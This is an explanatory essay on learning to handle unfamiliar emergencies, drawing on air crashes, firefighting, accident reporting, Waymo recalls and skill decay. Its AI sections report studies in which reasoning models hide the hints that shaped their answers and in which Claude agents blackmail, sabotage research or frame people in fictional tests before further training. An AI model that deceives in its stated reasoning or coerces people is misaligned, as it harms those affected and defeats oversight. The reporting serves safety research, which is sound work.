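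All the pilots knew how thrust affects an aeroplane, but nobody had trained them to fly one with thrust alone. They learned partly by experiment, as the rote group did with the control panel, and had enough height to survive their early mistakes. Afterwards, the NTSB had other DC-10 pilots try the same task in a simulator. It concluded that chance largely determined where and how the aeroplane would land, and that airlines could not usefully train crews for the task.

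Luck also affected how many people survived. Fitch was on board, the weather was clear, and it was daylight. Local hospitals were changing shifts, so twice the usual staff were available, and members of the Iowa Air National Guard were on duty at the airport. The crew reached the runway because they understood how the aeroplane worked, but with worse luck the same flying could have left no survivors.

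### Qantas Flight 32

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had almost the opposite problem. Most of their aircraft still worked, but they had to find out which parts. On 4 November 2010, a few minutes after the Airbus A380 left Singapore with 469 people on board, a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. Fragments went through the wing and cut fuel lines, hydraulic lines and hundreds of wires. The screens filled with alerts, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures for them.

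Those procedures treated each fault separately. One was for a fuel imbalance between the tanks and would have had the crew transfer fuel. The crew could see fuel leaking from the damaged wing, and they decided against the transfer because they did not trust the pipes. Captain Richard de Crespigny later wrote that he stopped trying to follow everything that had failed and asked what still worked, as if he were building a simple light aircraft from the remaining parts. He credited the idea to Gene Kranz and the Apollo 13 mission.

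The crew still checked their reasoning. They tested how the aircraft handled at the landing speed while they were still high enough to recover. Their landing software at first returned no result for the damaged aircraft. When they corrected an entry that assumed a wet runway, it calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare on the 4-kilometre runway. They landed safely, but one engine would not shut down and fuel was leaking near the hot brakes. They kept the passengers on board while firefighters dealt with both, and nobody was hurt.

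Five experienced pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because one captain was assessing de Crespigny and another was supervising the assessment. They also had fuel, good weather and nearly two hours. Much of their luck came earlier, and careful reasoning could not have replaced it. The fragments missed everyone on board, and the leaking fuel did not start a major fire.

Famous cases of improvisation are mostly successes, which makes improvisation look safer than it is. On Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in January 2000, the stabiliser jammed because a screw mechanism in the tail had worn out. The pilots went beyond their checklist and tried to free it with the trim motors. The stabiliser suddenly moved and put the aircraft into a dive. They recovered, but the mechanism failed completely about ten minutes later, and all 88 people on board died. The pilots reasonably thought a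 part was stuck, but they could not see how badly it was damaged. The NTSB recommended that crews with a jammed stabiliser stop at the end of the checklist and land.

### Recognising patterns

The American psychologist Gary Klein has argued that experts in emergencies do much less reasoning of this kind than people suppose. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. In about 80% of 156 decisions, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar kind and immediately thought of a suitable action, without comparing options.

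Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. An expert who recognizes a situation knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and which action usually works. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out that action to see whether it would go wrong, and if so, adjusts it or considers the next one. The expert takes the first action that seems good enough.

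In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in the basement, which the lieutenant did not know the house had. The lieutenant saved the crew by noticing that the fire did not fit the expected pattern, even without a correct explanation for the mismatch.

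These accounts come from interviews after the event, and people can be wrong about how they made a decision. A commander may forget brief reasoning, or may use scientific knowledge without mentioning it, as Lisk and colleagues note of clinicians.

The two views also overlap, because Klein's account includes causal knowledge. An expert needs some idea of what causes what to imagine how an action will turn out. The views differ mainly on how often people need this knowledge. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that people can trust their intuition only if the situation has regular patterns and they have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders can get that practice because they see many house fires, but no DC-10 pilot had repeated experience of flying without hydraulics.

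In Kieras and Bovair's second experiment, knowing how the device worked helped people most on their first attempt and made almost no difference once they had practised. Recognition is therefore likely to work better than understanding for an engine failure at take-off, which pilots can rehearse and must handle in seconds. Understanding is more useful in an unrehearsed emergency that leaves time to think and to try an action gently before relying on it. Few emergencies meet those conditions, though United 232 and Qantas 32 both did.

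### Driving models that write out their reasons

A driving model trained to imitate recordings of human drivers relies heavily on patterns, and those recordings contain few unusual situations. Some developers therefore train the model to describe the cause of a decision before making it, as Nvidia did with *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

The model takes in camera images and the car's recent movement. It writes a short explanation, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans a path for about the next six seconds. Nvidia fine-tuned it on 700,000 video clips, each with an explanation that links something visible in the scene to a specific driving decision. Explanations in earlier datasets often gave advice too vague to guide a car, such as to be cautious, or cited events that had not happened yet.

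Nvidia compared a driving model that writes out its reasons with a version that had trained on the same clips but planned a path without writing anything. In one test, each model proposed six paths, and Nvidia measured how far the best one was from the path the human driver took. Writing reasons reduced the average distance from 0.83 to 0.79 metres on ordinary scenes and from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, or 12%, on difficult ones. The gain was larger on difficult scenes, as one would expect if reasoning helps where learned patterns are not enough, but it was still modest.

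In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 17% of scenes (about 13) without reasons and 11% (about 8) with them. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. The average distance between incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed, at 0.86 kilometres without reasons and 0.87 with them. The other road users followed recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test could not show how the model would handle people who reacted to it.

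A good explanation is of little use if the car does something else. Nvidia tested this by using reinforcement learning to reward different parts of the model's output:

| What the training rewarded | Quality of reasons, out of 5 | Reasons that matched the planned path | Average error of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m |
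| Good reasons that matched the path | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m |

When Nvidia rewarded the model only for good reasoning, its explanations improved but it drove slightly worse. In one scene before this training, the model wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but the path it planned had the car stop halfway and stay there. Rewarding agreement between the explanation and the planned path largely fixed the problem. Adding a reward for safe paths reduced the rate of close encounters in this test from 6.2% to 3.7%.

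Even if the model's explanation agrees with the car's path, the explanation may not have caused the car to take that path. The part of the model that plans the path receives both the explanation and the images, so it could choose a path from the images alone that happens to agree with the explanation. Engineers could test this by changing the explanation while keeping the images the same. If the path did not change, the explanation was not guiding it.

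Anthropic ran a related test on language models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in only 39%. In the rest, the reasoning would have misled a reader about why the model chose its answer. Newer models may do better or worse, but an investigator cannot assume that an AI system's stated reason was the real one. The same is true of a pilot's stated reason, although colleagues can at least ask a pilot further questions.

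### Teaching AI systems reasons as well as rules

AI companies cannot list every situation their models will face, so some now try to teach the purpose behind a rule. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

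In the new text, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". The text also warns against the opposite mistake, in which the model acts on its own guess about people's deeper wishes and so takes the choice away from them. OpenAI says the model should point out consequences a person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. This approach suits a model that gives advice better than one that must act within seconds and has nobody to ask.

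Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI's Model Spec is still mainly a set of principles and rules for action. In many of its new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do when principles conflict. OpenAI has not yet published evidence that the new approach works. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods and that its models do not fully follow the Spec.

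Anthropic relies more on explanation. Its constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, explains why, and sets a small number of absolute prohibitions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on reasons changes behaviour more than training on examples of good conduct. It used fictional situations in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of runs. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples, measured in tokens, which are short fragments of text.

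| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with the AI also discussing its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

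The last result is the most striking because the training was so unlike the test. The AI in the training conversations only gave advice, yet the lesson carried over to an agent using tools. The model trained on those conversations also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations like those in the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Airline pilots similarly handled familiar versions of an emergency well but struggled with unfamiliar ones.

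The experiment does not completely separate the effect of reasons from the effect of other improvements in the replies. Claude wrote each reply and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training at all. The rewritten replies probably gave better reasons, but they may also have given better advice. A cleaner test would keep the advice the same and remove only the reasons.

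Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, which reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of this material showed the model itself resisting the temptation in the test, so the model must have learned something more general than a response to copy.

All this training teaches a model why some conduct is better, which is different from teaching it how a machine works. The agents that closed the cowl flap during an engine fire in the simulated cockpit had a sound purpose and a true general principle, but they were wrong about that aircraft. Kieras's participants got little help from general principles until they knew which control affected which part. An agent in charge of equipment would probably need to know the same about its own controls. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether explanations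 of how a machine works help a model handle new faults.

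## Learning from other people's accidents

Vicarious learning is learning from events that happened to someone else. It means that a pilot or an operator does not have to work out a response from first principles if someone else has already dealt with the same fault. People in a profession with hundreds of engine failures a year can learn a lot this way, provided that those who were not there hear about each one.

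### From a crash to a simulator exercise

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York. The crew let the speed fall until the control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. The wings were still producing enough lift, and lowering the nose would have prevented the stall. Instead, the captain pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

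The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) gives the captain's response as the probable cause. The investigators also asked why a qualified airline pilot would respond that way. Airline crews practised recovering at the first sign of a stall, usually knowing it was coming, and examiners expected them to lose very little height. The investigators concluded that this practice had not prepared the crew for an unexpected stall or for recovering from a full one. They recommended training in both, and simulators good enough to support it.

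The NTSB can only recommend, so the changes then depended on the FAA.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2009 | The accident |
| February 2010 | The NTSB publishes the cause and its recommendations |
| August 2012 | FAA guidance tells trainers to put lowering the nose ahead of keeping height |
| November 2013 | An FAA rule requires airlines to train pilots in full stalls |
| March 2016 | The FAA sets standards for simulators that reproduce a full stall |
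| March 2019 | Deadline for airlines to provide the training |

The process took ten years. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because most simulators could not reproduce a full stall accurately, and practising in them might have taught pilots the wrong response. But similar accidents can happen during such a delay. Air France 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic less than four months after the Colgan crash.

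### Reporting systems and case reviews

Investigators study accidents, which are few. Most dangerous events end harmlessly, and a profession hears about them only if somebody reports them.

In December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly missed the ground. That crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at TWA.

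The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened. Analysts read the report, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and then remove anything that would identify them. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and no crime or accident was involved.

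The system collects information that flight recorders do not capture, such as what a pilot expected to see or how a chart misled them. Its reports cannot be used to calculate how often such events happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported. Nobody can contact a reporter once their name has been removed, and analysts do not independently check most accounts.

The nuclear industry had a case similar to the TWA crash. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to tell its customers to keep the pumps running in such cases. The company had not sent out the instruction when operators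 at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, made the same mistake 18 months later.

American nuclear companies then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Plants send it operating-experience reports, which describe an event, the condition of the plant, the causes and the corrections. Its staff send the significant reports to every member and inspect each plant to see whether it has acted on them. Most reporting systems have no such inspections. Much of the material is confidential, which encourages candour but prevents outsiders from checking the conclusions. The reports also lose some of their effect at other plants, because a reader at a plant with different pumps has to decide whether the event could happen there.

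Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors review deaths and complications among their own patients. The doctors who treated the patient usually attend, so they can explain reasoning that isn't in the medical record. The meetings depend heavily on which cases someone chooses to present. Pierluissi and colleagues (2003), in *Discussion of Medical Errors in Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, sent observers to hear 332 cases at four American teaching hospitals. Harm from treatment featured in 72% of surgical cases but only 37% of internal medicine cases. Errors that caused harm featured in 42% of surgical cases and 18% of internal medicine cases. Surgeons may harm more patients than internists do, but internists also spent less of their meetings discussing mistakes.

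Hospital incident reports miss even more. The inspector general of the US health department compared the reports with harm that reviewers had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012). Staff had reported only 14% of the events, partly because they did not consider many of them reportable.

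### Do people learn from these stories?

People may read an accident report and still not change what they do. In *Using "War Stories" to Train for Adaptive Performance*, Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006) gave 59 firefighters case studies of past fires as part of their training in incident command. One group read versions in which the commander made errors with severe consequences, and the other read about the same fires managed without errors. The results gave some support to the idea that the error stories prepared firefighters better for new situations. Because both groups studied the same fires, the difference came from whether the stories included errors and their consequences. However, the experiment was small and did not follow the firefighters to real fires.

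*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) provides evidence from real emergencies of a sort. It covers ten years in which 71 heart surgeons performed more than 6,500 operations with a technique that was new to them. The researchers examined how a surgeon's later results depended on earlier successes and failures, both their own and their colleagues'. Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes.

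The researchers explain this by how people assign blame. A surgeon whose patient dies may put it down to bad luck or a very sick patient, and so see nothing to change, but will readily see a colleague's bad result as a mistake to avoid. This explanation fits the numbers, but the hospital records do not show what surgeons were thinking. A death may also lead a hospital to change its equipment or choose patients more carefully, which would improve everyone's results even if no individual learned much.

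Organisations seem to behave differently from individuals. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) used data on the world's orbital rocket launches from 1957 onward to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and their benefit faded more slowly.

Part of this follows from the arithmetic of rare events. The information in an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits. If one launch in ten fails, a success carries 0.15 bits and a failure 3.3, about 22 times as much. A failed launch also brings an investigation, which makes it harder to blame bad luck. But organisations that kept failing tended to leave the business, so those still launching after many failures may have been unusually good learners.

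### Samples of one or fewer

These studies all had many outcomes to count, but a nuclear operator or an airline may have had one serious accident in its history, or none. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) considers how an organisation can learn in that position.

Their first answer is to learn more from each event. An accident is one outcome, but it contains hundreds of decisions, observations and small consequences, and people in different jobs will interpret them differently. The Colgan investigators did this when they went from examining one pull on a control column to examining how the whole industry trained pilots to handle stalls.

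Their second answer is to use events that did not quite happen. An organisation can study near misses and construct hypothetical histories, as simulator instructors do when they ask what would have followed if the weather had been worse. The actual outcome was one of many possible outcomes. An organisation that treats it as inevitable will prepare too much for that outcome and too little for the others.

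Counting near misses helps with the statistics, up to a point. Suppose near misses occur at a rate λ_N and a share q of dangerous events end in an accident. The accident rate is then roughly

λ_A = qλ_N

when q is small. One accident in a decade is compatible with a true average of anything from about 0.03 to 5.6 per decade. Three hundred near misses narrow λ_N to between about 267 and 336. But q is still unknown, and an estimate of it from a single accident is as shaky as before. Near misses are better evidence of how accidents begin than of how often they will happen.

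March and colleagues also saw that the lesson of a near miss is ambiguous. When two aircraft pass too close, one person may conclude that the system nearly failed and another that it worked. They therefore distinguished reliable learning from valid learning. Learning is reliable if everyone in the organisation draws the same conclusion, even a wrong one, and valid if the conclusion helps them predict and control what happens next.

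### Hindsight, luck and the last accident

People reviewing an accident often draw the wrong lesson because they know how it ended. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases that had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and showed each reviewer one of the two versions. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary.

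Reviewers who judge the decisions in a case by their outcomes will blame people for decisions that were reasonable at the time. They may also overlook bad decisions that happened to turn out well.

The second mistake helped cause the loss of NASA's space shuttle Columbia. On 1 February 2003, it broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because insulating foam had hit the wing during launch and made a hole in it. Foam had been coming off for years, on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which there were pictures (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003). After foam damaged a booster rocket during a launch in October 2002, NASA kept flying the shuttles. With each safe landing, foam looked more like a maintenance problem and less like a danger to the crew. But if each flight that shed foam had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, there would still be a 30% chance that 60 of them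 in a row would end safely.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this tendency in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. Participants, some of whom worked for NASA, judged the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck saved the mission as when it succeeded.

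A third problem is that people can draw a lesson so narrow that it applies only to the last event. In December 1999, a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled several safety systems at once. The narrow lesson concerned sea walls on one French estuary. The wider one was that a single flood can knock out equipment that designers had counted as independent backups. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, write that European plants improved their defences afterwards and that Japanese operators knew of the event but did not do enough about it. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup power at Fukushima Daiichi. (Acton and Hibbs were writing with hindsight too, although Blayais was on record for eleven years before the tsunami.)

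Drawing the lesson broadly also carries a risk. American Airlines created its upset-recovery course in response to other airlines' loss-of-control accidents, and the course included an exaggerated wake-turbulence exercise that contributed to the crash of Flight 587.

### Accident reports in training text

An AI system can learn from someone else's accident in three ways. It can be trained on text about the accident, it can retrieve a stored lesson while it works, or its developer can change the software in every copy.

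The first happens more or less by default. The NTSB publishes its reports online, so most large language models have probably been pretrained on many of them. This teaches a model to answer questions about accidents, but the agents in the simulated cockpit show how different that can be from carrying out the procedure.

How accident reports are written may be part of the difficulty. An investigator knows the outcome and selects the observations that turned out to matter, while an agent in an emergency doesn't know the outcome and gets every observation, most of them irrelevant. Text can still change what a model does. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved AI systems made models blackmail less often. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with accident reports, which would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the reports and one without,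 in the same simulated emergencies.

A written accident report is even less useful to a self-driving car, because a network that learned to drive from sensor recordings can't use the report until engineers turn it into a scene.

### Lessons an agent stores for later

The second route doesn't change the model's parameters. After each task, the software writes notes on what the agent should remember. When a similar task comes up, it adds the most relevant notes to the model's input.

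Ouyang and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind called *ReasoningBank*. When an agent finishes a task, a language model judges whether it succeeded. A language model then turns the record of the attempt into a few short notes, each with a title, a one-line description and some advice. Successful attempts yield strategies and failed ones yield warnings. For the next task, the system finds the closest notes much as LeRAAT finds passages in a manual, by comparing lists of numbers. A common measure of closeness between two such lists, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

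cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

On WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites, the notes raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. On the 187 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded in 46.5% with notes from successes alone and 49.7% with notes from both successes and failures, a difference of six tasks that could easily be chance. An older method that stored reusable routines got worse when it was also given failures, falling from 44.4% to 42.2%, or four tasks. So there is fairly good evidence that agents benefit from memories of past tasks, but only weak evidence that they benefit specifically from failures.

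Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to nuclear emergencies in *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees*. Their agents answer questions in three stages, classifying the event that started the emergency, listing the safety functions that determine its outcome, and recommending what the operator should do. At each stage, one agent answers and another checks the answer. The software stores correct and wrong answers in separate libraries and, for each new question, retrieves the most similar example from each library. It also checks whether the retrieved mistake is relevant.

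The researchers report accuracy of up to 100%, as marked by experts, on scenarios the agents had not met. The agents gave written answers about 11 types of starting event and did not operate a plant, and a new scenario of a familiar type may need little more than the stored answer. The system also shares a weakness with a nuclear plant's file of operating experience, because retrieval finds cases described in similar terms and the useful precedent may look different. A search on "tsunami" might well rank a Pacific earthquake above a storm in a French estuary.

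Memory built from failures also depends on recognising failures, and this gets harder as agents improve. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 tasks out of 100, and the judge assessing its attempts is wrong 10% of the time. The judge will mark nine of the ten failures as failures, but also nine of the 90 successes. Half the stored warnings would then be against something that had worked. People at a hospital meeting can object to a bad lesson before it spreads. An agent's memory needs a similar check, such as a test that repeats the task with and without the note.

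### A fix for the whole fleet

The third route has no real human counterpart. A robotaxi company can install the same correction in every car, while an airline has to train its pilots one crew at a time, and some will forget. Stall training took ten years, but when Waymo corrected cars that drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, all 3,871 affected vehicles had new software 79 days after the first recorded incident.

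The table combines Waymo's filings to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, with press accounts of the later recall. The filings are *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and the amended version that NHTSA received on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | How Waymo responded |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures |
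| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June and installed new software from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Suspended freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November |

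The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned roadworks and let remote staff do more if a car entered them anyway. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

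The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November filing, which said the 6 November update was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three entries on Highway 101 near Burlingame happened three days later. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the eleven autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

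It is harder to tell whether the June fix had no effect or too small a one. There were 13 entries in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. But the fleet had grown by about 16%, and the filings do not give the freeway miles for either period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. The incidents are also not independent. The seven on 18 May are closer to one failure than to seven, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place.

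For the same reason, the three entries after the November update show only that the update had not eliminated the problem. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every four or five days. If incidents were independent, Waymo would need about 140 days without another to be 95% confident that a fix had cut that rate by at least 90%, because the upper limit on the daily rate after t days with no incidents is about 3/t. A company that returns its cars to the freeway within days of a fix has to rely on simulation and test tracks to know whether the fix worked.

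### What the filings give as the cause

The field for the cause of the defect is blank in both versions of Waymo's form for the June recall. Waymo comes closest to an explanation in its description of the defect, where it writes that the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

These are different failures. Better perception is what a car needs if it does not recognise a closed lane, but it would not help a car that recognises the closure and enters anyway, perhaps to avoid stopped traffic. That car has its priorities wrong. The "and/or" leaves unclear how many cars failed in each way. The software addressed both failures, which was sensible if Waymo was unsure, but this makes the recurrence hard to interpret. The phrase Wilkins quotes from November, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes,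 combines the two again.

Waymo's filings don't explain why the system had learned or been programmed to rank hazards as it did, or why testing missed the problem. A report on the Colgan crash would be similarly incomplete if it recorded only that the captain pulled back on the column. Waymo may well know the reasons. In May it restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, so it presumably thought it had done so by 25 June. A recall form is also not an accident investigation, but nobody outside the company can check Waymo's diagnosis, and the events of the autumn suggest that it was wrong or incomplete.

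The safety researcher Phil Koopman had doubted Waymo's process in June. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* lists three hazards (flooded roads, stopped school buses and construction zones) for which Waymo made a quick fix, kept operating and then had more incidents. He asked what had changed to make the next fix work, and whether driving software that is learned as a whole is harder to correct than software made of separate rules. He also thought Waymo should have investigated after the first car on 11 April. That criticism is easier to make in hindsight, knowing that twelve more cars followed, but his other criticisms are sound, and they became stronger in the autumn, when the problem returned even after a full recall.

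A fleet-wide fix also reaches only one company's cars. Waymo's software did not help another company's robotaxis, just as United's warning did not help TWA's pilots. The other company's engineers would have to rely on public records such as the AI Incident Database (2026), which grouped the 13 spring events in one entry two days after Waymo's filing. That entry repeats what Waymo disclosed, so it doesn't give the cause either.

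### Staying stopped

Waymo's other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Chinese news site Jiemian reports in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) that a car might stop for an officer's gesture but then enter the junction without permission. The recall covers software from before an update on 17 September, so Waymo had a fix two months before it filed the recall.

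The defect closely resembles an earlier one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. It sent a correction to all the affected cars in November 2025. In both cases the car recognised the order to stop but did not treat it as lasting until someone lifted it. The two defects may have had unrelated causes in the software. If the causes were related, Waymo's correction changed how the cars behaved around buses but left the general mistake in place.

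On 10 November, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The September update, then nearly two months old, covered an officer's gestures at a junction, but these officers were using moving cars to hold traffic back. A driver who understands why police stop traffic doesn't need a separate lesson for each way they do it. Waymo could check whether its software has learned something this general by leaving one kind of stop order, such as a road worker's hand-held sign, out of the training scenes and then testing the car on it.

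## Skill decay in people and forgetting in AI models

A pilot who learns a lesson from someone else's accident may not need it for years, and may have forgotten it by then. Skill decay is psychologists' term for the loss of a trained skill over a period without use. An AI model does not lose abilities through disuse, but its developers can erase them by training it on something else.

### How fast unused skills fade

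Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test, went without practice for a while and took the test again. The researchers measured the change as

d = (M_later − M_trained) / S

where M_trained is the average score straight after training, M_later is the average on the second test, and S is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A d of −1 means the average fell by one standard deviation.

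| Time without practice | Number of results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.03 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.54 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.95 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.42 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.04 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.28 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.28 means the average person now does worse than 90% of people did right after training. The losses do not grow steadily with time because each row comes from different studies of different tasks, so the table is good evidence that skills fade but not a reliable way to estimate how fast.

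*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) used far more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Tatel and Ackerman estimated that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months without use if the test measures accuracy, 13 months if it measures speed, and 11 months if it measures both. These are averages over many tasks and can be wrong for any one job. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers only research relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss (d = −0.38) and no clear linear relationship between the amount lost and the length of disuse.

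Arthur and colleagues also found that accuracy faded more than speed, with accuracy falling by an average of 1.00 standard deviations and speed by 0.32. One possible reason is that people reach perfect accuracy early in training, before they have finished learning. A trainer who stops at the first perfect run may therefore stop too soon.

People lost more skill on mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75). They also lost much more when the second test took place in different conditions from the training (2.07 against 0.94). Only four results covered different conditions, but they matter here because real emergencies rarely match the conditions of training.

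### How often to practise resuscitation

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) keeps some blood flowing after a patient's heart has stopped. The rescuer pushes hard and fast on the chest and gives breaths. Several studies found large losses in CPR skill within months, although a physical skill might be expected to last.

Mokhtari Nori, Saghafinia and colleagues (2012), in *CPR Training for Nurses*, tested 112 nurses on a 20-point scale. Their average score was 10.67 before a four-hour CPR course, 17.81 after it and 15.26 ten weeks later, a loss of over a third of the gain. In *Knowledge and psychomotor skills of nursing students in North Cyprus*, 89.2% of students used the correct compression technique a month after training, but only 50% did six months later. The share who knew the correct depth fell less, from 85.5% to 69.4%.

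Skill at chest compressions may fade quickly because it requires accuracy. A rescuer has to push to a particular depth, and without a device that measures depth, pushing too gently feels much like pushing correctly.

Short, frequent sessions seem to help. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of training in resuscitating children, found that as little as two minutes of practice a month could improve performance. Studies with at least monthly sessions generally found improvements, while those with less frequent sessions had mixed results. The review could not link the gains directly to patients' outcomes, and it reports that frequent sessions can cause many people to drop out.

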